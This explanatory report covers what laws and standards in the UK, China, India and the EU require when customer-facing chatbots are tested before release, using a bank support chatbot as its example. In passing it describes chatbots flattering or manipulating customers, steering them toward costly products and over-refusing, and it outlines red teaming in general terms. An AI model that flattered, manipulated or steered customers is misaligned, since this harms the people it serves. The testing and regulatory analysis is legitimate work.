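# Pre-release testing of AI services: what laws and standards ask of customer-facing chatbots

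## What pre-release testing is and which chatbots it concerns

Pre-release testing of an AI system means checking it against stated criteria before customers or the public can use it. Standards for aircraft software, medical devices and cars have long required structured checks before a product goes into use. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) found no equivalent for the AI systems that firms in regulated industries now run. Lawmakers, standards bodies and supervisors in many countries have begun to call for such checks, but they disagree about which AI services need them and who should decide that a service has passed.

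This report concerns customer-facing chatbots, which are conversational AI systems that a business or public body uses to deal with its customers by text or voice. They differ from companion chatbots, which offer an ongoing social or emotional relationship, and from general assistants such as ChatGPT, which are themselves the product. Customers tend to take a support chatbot's answer as the firm's answer, so its mistakes can have serious consequences. *Multi-Level Testing of Conversational AI Systems* (Masserini, 2026) cites Air Canada's assistant, which misinformed passengers, and a New York City chatbot that suggested illegal practices to businesses.

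The example from here on is a bank's support chatbot. It answers customers' questions about fees, disputed payments and refunds, and it runs on a language model that the bank bought from another company.

### How such a chatbot works and who controls it

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot why a card payment abroad cost extra. The message first passes through an input filter, which blocks abusive requests or removes sensitive details. A search system then finds the passages in the bank's documents that are closest in meaning to the question, perhaps a page of the price list and a help article. The model receives these passages with the question and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers do not normally see, such as to answer only from the bank's documents and to give no investment advice. The model writes a reply, and an output filter checks it before it reaches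 the customer. Engineers call the middle part of this process, fetching documents for the model to answer from, retrieval-augmented generation. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, lists the same typical components.

Many chatbots also have tools, which are connections to other software that let the model look up a payment, cancel a card or open a dispute. A mistake by one of these chatbots can change a customer's account as well as mislead the customer. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who has lost a wallet and asks the bank to freeze a card. Under the bank's policies, and given the card's transaction history, the chatbot should cancel the card instead, but it can only work that out by finding the right documents and applying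 them to the account.

The British government's GOV.UK Chat answers questions about public services, and Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the team built it. Anthropic's models write the answers, and an Amazon model handles the search. The system draws only on guidance from the government's website and leaves out pages that contain personal information. Before answering, a model sorts each message by type (a greeting, a request for advice, a question that the guidance can answer) and picks a way of responding. One filter blocks inappropriate questions and another checks the answers.

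Control over all this is usually split. The model developer trains the general-purpose model and decides when to update or retire it. In EU law, the provider is whoever places the chatbot on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider typically designs the search, the filters and much of the system prompt. The deployer is the organisation that uses the chatbot under its own authority, in this case the bank. A bank that builds its own chatbot around a bought-in model is both provider and deployer. If the bank instead rents a finished product from a software vendor, it may control little beyond the documents, a few settings and the account systems it connects.

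Faults can enter at any of these points. Tuan and Sanyal ran an AI system at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers against sanctions lists. They ran it in "shadow mode", alongside normal operations but without using it to make decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the vendor, was liable for a missed match. A test of the model alone would probably not have found the configuration fault. Yet much current work on AI testing concerns the underlying models rather than the finished applications, according to *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, AI Verify Foundation's account of a Singapore-led pilot that paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms.

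### Being trusted and deserving trust

Standards documents distinguish between trust in an AI system and the system's trustworthiness. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), from two international standards bodies, defines trust as the degree of confidence that users or others have that a system will behave as intended. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A later ISO/IEC vocabulary, *Trustworthiness* (2022), keeps that wording and adds that verifiability includes measurement and objective evidence. A warm tone might make customers trust a chatbot more without making it more trustworthy, so a survey showing that customers trust a chatbot can't establish that their trust is justified.

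Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 73% of the app users who answered a survey found the chatbot useful. This figure measures users' opinions. The document also reports a 90% accuracy score, which is closer to evidence of trustworthiness because subject experts and automated tools checked the chatbot's answers against official guidance.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a framework that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The foundation for the others is that a system is "valid and reliable", meaning that it demonstrably does its intended job and keeps doing it. The other six are safety, security against attacks and breakdowns, accountability backed by openness about the system, outputs that people can understand, privacy, and fairness. The list leaves a gap for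 a bank's customers, because an accurate, secure and private chatbot could still steer them towards whatever earns the bank most. The ISO/IEC definition leaves the same gap, because its "stakeholders" include both the bank and its customers, whose expectations may conflict.

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a draft that NIST withdrew in 2023, drew on a well-known model of trust between people. In that model, people trust others for their ability, their benevolence (goodwill towards the person trusting) and their integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). For a chatbot, ability corresponds to whether its answers are reliable, while benevolence and integrity correspond to whether it serves the customer. The second question applies even if software has no goodwill, because the bank's instructions and the developer's training can make a chatbot act for the customer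 or against them.

Reliable answers must first be accurate, which for a support chatbot mostly means getting the firm's own terms right, such as the current fee or the deadline for disputing a payment. A model with broad knowledge of banking can still get these wrong. Answers should also be consistent, so that customers with the same problem get the same answer however they word the question. If the chatbot answers a question correctly nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance that four customers in a row all get the right answer is about 66% (0.9⁴).

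A chatbot also has to indicate when it is uncertain, because it cannot answer every question. Otherwise it often produces a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. GOV.UK Chat asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. When the guidance covers only part of a request, it gives a partial answer and makes clear that the answer is partial. When a case needs a member of staff, the chatbot should hand the customer over to someone who can act. GOV.UK Chat could not yet do this when its pilots ended, though some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal details.

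A fluent, accurate chatbot can still fail to serve the customer. It may flatter an angry customer by assuring them that a refund is certainly due, a habit researchers call sycophancy. It may manipulate, using guilt or false urgency to stop someone closing an account. Hidden commercial steering is harder to spot, because every statement about a recommended account may be true while the chatbot leaves out a cheaper one. Customers also need the chatbot to keep what they say confidential. Someone disputing a payment may mention an illness or a debt, and would not expect those details to reach another customer or a sales team.

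Published test guidance covers reliable answers in much more depth than loyalty. IMDA's kit covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (messages written to override the chatbot's safeguards). Data leakage directly concerns confidentiality, but the list does not include flattery or commercial steering.

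### Kinds of test

Ordinary software tests often compare an output with one correct result. Masserini explains that this works badly for chatbots because customers can word the same request in practically unlimited ways, and many different replies may be correct. The same message can also produce different replies, so passing a test once proves little. And the tester has to check the system's actions as well as its words.

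The simplest approach is still to script a set of customer messages, note what an acceptable reply must contain, and rerun the set after each change. Some tools generate such scripts automatically, and others add synonyms and paraphrases to check whether the chatbot still replies acceptably when the wording changes.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. IMDA likens it to an exam with a question paper, a grading scale and a marker. The marker may be a person, a simple program or another language model. A language model is quick but can be inconsistent and may give long answers higher scores. Public benchmarks won't have questions about this bank's fees, so the bank would have to write its own. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one.

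Sets of that size catch common faults but miss rare ones. If a fault appears in one conversation in a thousand, 200 randomly chosen questions have only about an 18% chance of revealing it. IMDA warns about rare failures, but its estimate of the effort needed to detect them looks too low. It says that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. If the prompts are independent, it takes about 92,000.

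In red teaming, testers look for failures by trying to make the system misbehave. They might disguise a forbidden request, for instance, or wear down the system's safeguards over a long conversation. For a bank, the attacker may be a fraudster posing as a customer. *FraudBench* (2026) simulates such a caller, and the right outcome may be that the chatbot refuses the request or escalates the case, whereas a test of helpfulness would reward it for completing the request. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, was involved in red teaming GOV.UK Chat. Anthropic, the model's developer, also worked with the team on safeguards and red teaming, according to a government answer to a parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

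Simulated customers allow longer and more ordinary conversations. In the τ-Knowledge test, a language model plays the customer of a fictional bank with 698 documents of product details, policies and procedures. The simulated customer follows rules at key points in the conversation. For example, if the chatbot freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The test then compares the bank's database at the end with the correct final state, so the chatbot fails if the wrong card is still active, however polite the conversation was. The simulated customer is the weak point of this method. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated shoppers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions, and that changing the model behind the shopper changed a chatbot's success rate by up to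 nine percentage points.

User trials have real people use the system. In GOV.UK Chat's first public pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. The team also asked 15 people to keep diaries for a week, scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, and ran 99 remote sessions in which participants worked through five timed tasks.

The last step is often a limited launch, where the organisation opens the service quietly or to a small group before announcing it. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) describes a "soft launch" on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and an official launch on 14 May. More than 7,800 people used the chatbot between those dates. A limited launch is, strictly speaking, already a release, since any mistakes affect real users, but it shows how people behave when nobody has given them a task.

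These methods judge the chatbot by its output. IMDA also recommends testing the components separately, because a correct answer can hide a fault. For example, the model may give the right fee even though the search fetched irrelevant documents. IMDA does not set a universal pass mark. It leaves each organisation to choose its own, because a medical diagnosis tool and a general enquiry service need different levels of accuracy.

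### Four forms of duty

Laws and official guidance differ most in how far they leave such choices to the company. Under the strictest approach, the bank could not open its chatbot to customers until a public authority had reviewed the evidence and approved the release, much as a new medicine needs a licence before sale.

Under self-declared conformity, the law sets requirements and the provider itself checks that its product meets them. The provider signs a declaration and keeps the evidence, which the authorities can demand later. Many products with the EU's CE mark are sold this way. For some products, the law also requires an independent body to check the work, which makes the process more like approval.

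A documented risk assessment is a looser requirement. The organisation writes down what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what it will do about it. Test results are obvious evidence to include, but the law may not require any particular test or set a pass mark, in which case a firm could comply with a careful assessment even if its chatbot is mediocre.

Recommended testing creates no legal duty in itself. IMDA's kit, for example, is a set of voluntary guidelines that the agency wrote after a pilot with over 30 companies and a consultation that brought comments from more than 60. A firm may still follow such guidance because a large client insists on it, or because it expects a court to ask what precautions it took.

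For any compulsory form of testing, the law must also specify which company is responsible. If the model developer is responsible, the bank's price list and the instructions in the system prompt may go unchecked. If the bank is responsible, it must answer for a model that it did not train and may be unable to inspect.

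## The case for tests that every public chatbot must pass

Under the strictest position, every chatbot must pass a test before public release, whatever its intended use. Chinese regulators have come closest to writing this into law. British parliamentarians made a similar argument in November 2026, comparing chatbots to medicines and air fryers, which a company can't lawfully sell just because it believes they are safe.

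Supporters of mandatory tests argue that firms should have to prove their chatbots safe, because a firm gains from releasing early while its users carry the risk and cannot inspect the product. They add that a single fault recurs in every conversation that triggers it, and that withdrawing a product after release works badly. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a plush bunny with a built-in chatbot, on sale for children aged three and over, that gave sexual replies when campaigners asked it a young child's questions. The campaigners say that Amazon removed the toy, but that it was back on sale after about 48 hours. On 20 November, 52 MPs and peers asked the Business Secretary to halt sales of chatbot toys to children until they are proved safe.

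Every chatbot needs testing, not only those sold for risky purposes, because people ignore the stated purpose. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (2026), an informal group of MPs and peers, heard that the greatest risks in mental health come from systems just outside the rules for medical devices, which people use "as if they were therapists". One witness, Til Wykes, reported that models instructed to behave like therapists succeeded only about 45% of the time. If the duty to test depends on the stated purpose, a company can avoid it by stating a less risky one.

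### Medicines and air fryers

In a House of Lords exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a peer asked whether AI resembled medicines, which do great good but are open to abuse, and argued that "some uses must not be allowed without prior approval". The minister agreed that AI could do good or ill, but denied that AI services were escaping regulation and pointed out that many chatbots were already in scope. Because the peer spoke of *some* uses, the remark supports licensing dangerous chatbots more clearly than licensing all of them.

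Regulating chatbots like medicines would require official approval before each launch, and probably trials with real users. The Oxford Internet Institute has called for such trials. In its study, people who consulted language models about medical scenarios made no better decisions than people who searched online or relied on their own judgment. Participants often did not know what information the model needed, and the replies mixed good and poor recommendations. Exam questions would miss this problem, because a model may answer them correctly and still fail to get the right answer across to a user.

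A manufacturer can sell an air fryer without a licence if it signs a declaration that the product meets the legal safety requirements. Under the same regime, a provider could launch a chatbot on the day it finished testing. The weak point is the standard that the provider would declare it had met. Engineers have agreed limits for insulation and surface temperature, but there is no such limit for how often a chatbot may be wrong about a refund.

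At present, British product safety law imposes neither regime on a standalone chatbot. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, under which ministers can rewrite product safety rules, defines a product as a tangible item that results from a method of production. Software inside a toy can make the toy unsafe, so ministers can act against the bunny. The same software on a website is not a tangible item. The Act is also mainly about danger to health, safety and property, so a bank customer who loses money through a wrong answer would fit it poorly even if Parliament widened the definition. (Liability law, which settles who pays after harm, is a separate matter.)

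Other laws on data, discrimination and online content apply to chatbots, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told a UK parliamentary committee that very few rules cover the development, sale or purchase of AI outside safety fields such as medicine. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator, but with rules proportionate to risk, and it discusses prior approval only for high-risk activities. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has a section on safety evidence before release, but it covers the most capable models. Britain therefore has a campaign for testing chatbot toys and several proposals for testing dangerous AI, but no worked-out scheme for testing every chatbot.

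### How a service reaches the public in China

China operates a scheme of this kind under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, pictures, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Their stated aims include national security, "social public interests" and the rights of citizens and organisations.

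China's draft rules of April 2023 would have required a security assessment before any generative AI product served the public. Article 17 of the final text limited this duty to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in a Chinese-language overview of the country's AI regulations, show that the same criterion determines who must file under two earlier sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms (2022) and synthetic media (2023). The criterion has no numerical threshold. A general assistant that millions of people question about the news clearly meets it, but a shop's returns assistant might not.

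Under *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, a provider covered by the rule that built on another company's foundation model had to choose one already on file with the authorities. Once it has a model, the provider writes its test questions and runs the assessment, either itself or through an outside agency. For each requirement it records "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. If the assessment is done in-house, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality must sign the report. The provider submits the report when it files with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, through the provincial office. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the TC260 document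 as the standard used for the assessment under Article 17.

Up to this point the procedure resembles the air fryer's, since the company tests its own product and signs for the result. But the company can't launch until the regulator accepts the filing, and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with their own questions. In practice, filing works much like a licence. A company that only connects its application to a model already on file can take a lighter route and register with the local office.

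### The 31 risks and the questions about them

The TC260 document has since become a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) keeps the list of 31 risks and the main numbers. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but regulators use it to support filing, which is compulsory for the services concerned.

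The provider has to write at least 2,000 test questions, spread over all 31 risks, and update them at least once a month.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | subversion of state power, harm to the national image, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
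| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical or financial information | 2 | grossly inaccurate answers, answers that cannot help the user | 20 |

The assessor draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and people judge the answers. The assessor also draws at least 1,000 questions for which software checks the answers, using keywords or a classifier. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

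A separate test measures refusals, using two more sets of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse the questions in the first set and answer those in the second, which cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. The assessor samples at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

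The 2024 document made these refusal marks mandatory. The current standard lists them and the sizes of the question sets only in an appendix of reference methods, but keeps the 90% mark in the main text. It also requires people to check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Only the model's developer can do that check. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, thinks it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter clauses while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

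### What the pass marks allow

Take a sample of 1,000 answers. The chatbot passes with 900 clean answers, so up to 100 may contain prohibited content. This does not mean that one ordinary conversation in ten may break the rules, since the questions deliberately probe the risks. On the refusal test, the chatbot may answer up to 15 of the 300 questions that it should have refused, and may refuse up to 15 of the 300 that it should have answered. (Chance matters as well: a chatbot whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass a single check roughly half the time.)

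The 90% is an average over all 31 risks, which matters more than the figure itself because a chatbot can fail every question on one risk and still pass. Suppose a provider writes exactly 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 50 on health-based discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those, and a chatbot that failed all 25 but passed everything else would score 97.5%. The two risks in the last row of the table need only 40 questions between them, or about 20 in the sample. A chatbot that gave a grossly wrong or useless answer to all 20 could score 98%.

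Those two risks are the closest the scored test comes to measuring the quality of answers, and they apply only to sensitive services. For other chatbots, the standard requires "technical measures" to reduce errors, which the assessor checks by reading the company's documents rather than by measuring an error rate. The test also has no questions on whether the chatbot admits uncertainty, answers consistently or hands difficult cases to staff. Privacy is on the list, and "violation of business ethics" might cover hiding a cheaper account from a customer, but the standard doesn't define the phrase. The test mostly checks whether a chatbot will produce content that the state prohibits.

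### Rules for services that imitate people

China's earlier rules concentrated on content safety, algorithms and data protection and gave little guidance on chatbots that act like people, according to *China's new AI rules* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. To cover such chatbots, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government departments issued interim measures on human-like AI interaction services (2026), which took effect on 15 July 2026.

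The measures cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and speech and provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not flatter or indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. They also may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or design a service to addict users or replace human contact. When a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI. It must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives.

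Several events trigger a safety assessment and a report to the provincial office:

- the launch of a human-like service, or the addition of such features to an existing one;
- a major change to the service because of new technology;
- one million registered users, or 100,000 active users a month;
- a safety risk that could affect national security or the public interest.

The authorities can also order an assessment. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins interprets the first trigger as requiring the assessment before launch. App stores must check that the assessment was done before they list an app. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) even when someone's life or health has been harmed, but the authorities can order a provider to stop the service.

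Flattery and manipulation, which the 2025 test leaves out, are therefore now unlawful for these services, but it is less clear whether anyone tests for them. The assessment must cover safety measures, training data, the handling of users in crisis, the number and ages of users and the time they spend, the protection of minors and older people, complaints, and the correction of known problems. Time spent is a rough sign of dependence, but the list includes no measure of flattery or manipulation, and the rules set no pass mark. Dong and Wang (2026), in a Chinese law journal, criticize the definitions and propose an advance risk test among their remedies.

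The final text of these rules expressly excludes customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as they involve no continuing emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft of December 2025 applied to any service that imitated a person and interacted emotionally with users, without the word "continuing". So even China, which has come closest to a universal test, chose in its newest rules to treat chatbots differently depending on what they do.

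### Permission without a test: India in March 2024

India briefly asked companies to get permission before releasing some AI models, but didn't specify any tests a chatbot had to pass. On 1 March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory. Anyone who wanted to offer Indian users an "under-tested" or unreliable AI model was to get the government's explicit permission first and label the output as possibly wrong. At the time, ministers were angry about how Google's Gemini chatbot had answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

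Founders and investors protested that start-ups would have to wait for officials' approval. Lawyers doubted that a ministry could create a licensing duty through an advisory. The advisory did not define "under-tested", set any criteria or give officials a deadline for replying. Within days the responsible minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the requirement to get permission but kept the one on labels.

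The protests are the most likely reason for the retreat. They are an argument against licences with unwritten conditions, but not against testing itself, because the ministry had proposed no test. A company facing the Chinese standard can at least read the pass mark and work towards it.

### Cost, delay and control of speech

The most practical objection is the amount of work. The Chinese test involves marking at least 1,600 answers by hand, 1,000 for content and 600 for refusals, which takes about 53 hours at two minutes each. The team behind GOV.UK Chat marked over a thousand answers by hand, so a bank or a government department could manage it. Writing and updating 2,000 questions takes far longer, and a small shop could hardly do it alone. Supporters can reply that small firms mostly buy finished products, which the vendor can test once for many customers. That works for prohibited content,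 which is the same in every shop, but not for each shop's own prices and policies.

The objection that mandatory tests cause delay is harder to answer. One company told the *Financial Times* that it failed its first review without a clear explanation and that the whole process took months. Unlike a medicine, a chatbot may change every week after approval, as its owner updates its model, instructions or documents. If each change needed approval, firms would put off corrections as well as new features. The Chinese standard leaves reassessment after an important update to the company, which is sensible but moves the regime back towards self-declaration. Still, delays have not stopped the industry. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 services that had completed filing by the end of 2024, although that figure leaves out companies that gave up or never applied.

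Strict tests can also make a chatbot refuse too much, since refusing is the safest way to avoid prohibited content. The 5% limit is a good response in principle because it penalises a chatbot that avoids whole subjects, but its value depends on which questions are in the set. A chatbot could answer all 300 sampled questions about history and culture and still refuse to talk to a customer about debt.

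Universal testing can also give a government control over speech. China's list of risks starts with subversion of state power and goes on to harming the national image, and a government that can keep a chatbot from the public for such reasons can keep criticism from the public too. Defenders of universal testing outside China would answer that another country could keep the question sets, samples and pass marks but replace the political risks with wrong advice, manipulation and leaked personal details. It could, but someone would still have to write the list, and the Indian advisory shows how quickly a government can demand reliable models after an answer offends it. Self-declaration lowers this risk because no official decides whether a chatbot can launch. The risk is also much greater for a general assistant, which people ask about politics, than for a chatbot that discusses card payments,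 which is a reason to treat the two differently rather than require a single test for every public chatbot.

### The bank's chatbot under each regime

Suppose the bank wants to open its support chatbot to customers in China. The 2023 measures apply because the chatbot generates text for the public, but the rules on human-like services don't, because it offers customer service without continuing emotional interaction. Whether the chatbot needs the full assessment depends on how officials interpret "public opinion attributes". If it runs on a model already on file, the bank may only have to register the chatbot.

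Suppose the bank's chatbot takes the whole test. Because the chatbot is specialised, the bank may leave irrelevant subjects such as history out of the questions the chatbot must answer, as long as it includes them in the questions the chatbot must refuse. The chatbot could refuse political questions, insult nobody and score 97%, yet tell a customer the next morning that card payments abroad are free, when the bank began charging for them in the spring.

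The test would not have caught this, because the answer contains no prohibited content and an outdated fee is hardly "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge", the standard's description of serious inaccuracy in sensitive services. A medicine-style licence would catch it only if the regulator had the bank's current price list and retested against it after every change. Under an air-fryer regime, the bank would sign its own declaration, and the result would depend on whether the standard behind it required questions about fees. The bank could write such questions itself, but the Chinese standard does not require it to.

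## The case for compulsory testing of high-risk uses only

A narrower position is that tests should be compulsory only for uses of AI that can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Other chatbots would only have to tell people they are dealing with a machine. The EU's AI Act is the main law built on this principle, and under it the bank could launch a chatbot that explains fees without testing any of its answers.

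The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official introduction to the law, bases this case on the claim that most AI systems pose little or no risk. Supporters would use the limited supply of testers and money where mistakes are hardest to undo. A customer who is told the wrong fee can complain and get the money back, but someone refused a mortgage because a system misread their income may lose the house and never learn why. The Commission also says that people often cannot find out how a system reached a decision about hiring or public benefits.

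Tests are also more informative when the tester knows what a system is for. China's standard, which has to suit every public chatbot, mostly checks for prohibited content, whereas a test for a credit tool can check whether it assesses borrowers correctly.

The main objection is that small harms add up. If a bank's chatbot handles a million conversations a year, misstates a fee in 1% of them and costs each of those customers €20, they lose €200,000 in total. Supporters can answer that EU consumer law already prohibits misleading customers about a service, with or without AI. That law helps customers who notice the mistake, but many will not notice a charge that small.

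### What a high-risk system has to pass

Article 9 of the Act, as amended in July 2026, sets out the testing rules (European Commission, *Article 9*). Under Article 9(6), testing should help the provider choose measures against the risks it has identified, and ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9(7) allows tests in real-world conditions. Under Article 9(8), the provider may test at any point in development but must test before selling the system or putting it into service. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

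A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of applicants whose income the system reads correctly. A probabilistic threshold sets how often the system may be wrong. Suppose a provider wants to be 95% confident that its system reads at least 98% of incomes correctly. It can show this if the system reads 149 randomly chosen cases without error, because a system that was right only 98% of the time would do so less than 5% of the time. To allow for one error, the provider would have to plan for 236 cases. The provider has to set the threshold before testing, because otherwise it could score 94% and then decide that 93% was enough.

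The Act sets no numerical pass mark, so each provider chooses its own, and a careless provider may choose a low one. Article 9(5) limits this freedom by requiring the remaining risk to be acceptable, but the provider is the first to judge whether it is.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the system. Cybersecurity includes resisting inputs crafted to make the model fail. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A bank that buys a credit tool can therefore compare its stated accuracy with that of rival products and check it against the bank's own results. Article 15 does not require anyone to give the accuracy figure to the loan applicant.

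Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit, the provider does it. The provider examines its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government to assess products. AI in a regulated product such as a medical device goes through that product's own procedure, which often involves an outside body. A substantial modification to any high-risk system requires a new assessment.

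For a tool that decides who gets a mortgage, the Act requires far more evidence from the provider than it does for an ordinary chatbot. In most cases, though, nobody outside the company has to review that evidence before launch.

### How a chatbot becomes high-risk

The same model can power a high-risk chatbot and an unregulated one, because classification depends on use. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas:

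- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within these areas, only the specific uses on the list count as high-risk. Under essential services, for example, the list includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, deciding their eligibility for public benefits, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

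The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how to apply this test. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the Commission then extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Neither the draft nor the final text binds the courts, but supervisors will probably start from the Commission's reading.

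The draft makes it harder for companies to avoid testing by simply stating a harmless purpose, as supporters of universal testing warn they will. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. But this only helps with uses listed in Annex III. The list does not mention emotional support, so a general chatbot that people use as a therapist is not covered by the testing rules unless it counts as a medical device.

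Under Article 25, a company that changes a chatbot's intended purpose can also take on the provider's duties, including testing. A bank would take on these duties if it bought an ordinary support chatbot and then instructed it to judge whether customers can afford a loan.

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system whose purpose is on the list if the system does not materially influence decisions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. The provider decides whether the exception applies, but supervisors can challenge its decision. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or reliability.

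The European Commission's examples show where it would draw these lines.

| System | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers a benefits officer's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk | Its answers materially influence the decision |
| Chatbot that gives the officer facts about the applicant, such as their age | Exempt under Article 6(3) | It evaluates nothing, and the officer must review what it provides |
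| Customer support that helps people complete a credit application | Not on the list | It takes no part in the credit assessment |
| System that handles complaints about a loan decision | Not on the list, unless it also evaluates creditworthiness | Complaints are usually a separate stage |
| System that scores a consumer for a loan or mortgage | High-risk | The score helps decide access to money |

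The distinction between facts and evaluation is easy to state, but it is not a very good guide to which errors cause harm. An error about someone's age can lose them a benefit, just as wrong legal advice can. The exemption is safe only if the officer checks the chatbot's output, and a busy officer may stop checking if the chatbot is usually reliable.

The credit support example is even more lenient. The Commission would leave a chatbot off the list even if it gives applicants "dynamic feedback" on how their answers may affect the chance of approval. A self-employed customer who hears that approval is unlikely may give up before applying. The bank would then have no refusal on record, and the law would not have required anyone to test the chatbot that discouraged the customer.

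Two other parts of the draft are stricter. A provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list either, because human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's task is minor enough for the exception.

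### What remains for customer service

Annex III does not list customer service, so the Act does not require an ordinary support chatbot to be tested before release. Its provider and deployer must still support their staff's understanding of AI, and the developer of the underlying model may have separate duties. Article 5 also applies to every chatbot, though it does not require ordinary support chatbots to be tested for manipulation before release. It forbids manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause them significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. A chatbot that invented a deadline to push someone into a ruinous loan might break this rule. One that used guilt to keep a customer from closing an account probably would not, because the harm is too small.

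Article 50(1) contains the duty that customers will notice. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks in some AI-generated content, which customers do not see. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

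The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list customer support, complaints handling and finance among the settings covered. The law makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission would not normally apply it to helpdesk chatbots, whose replies customers may mistake for a person's. It reasons that customers can know such chatbots exist without recognising one in a conversation.

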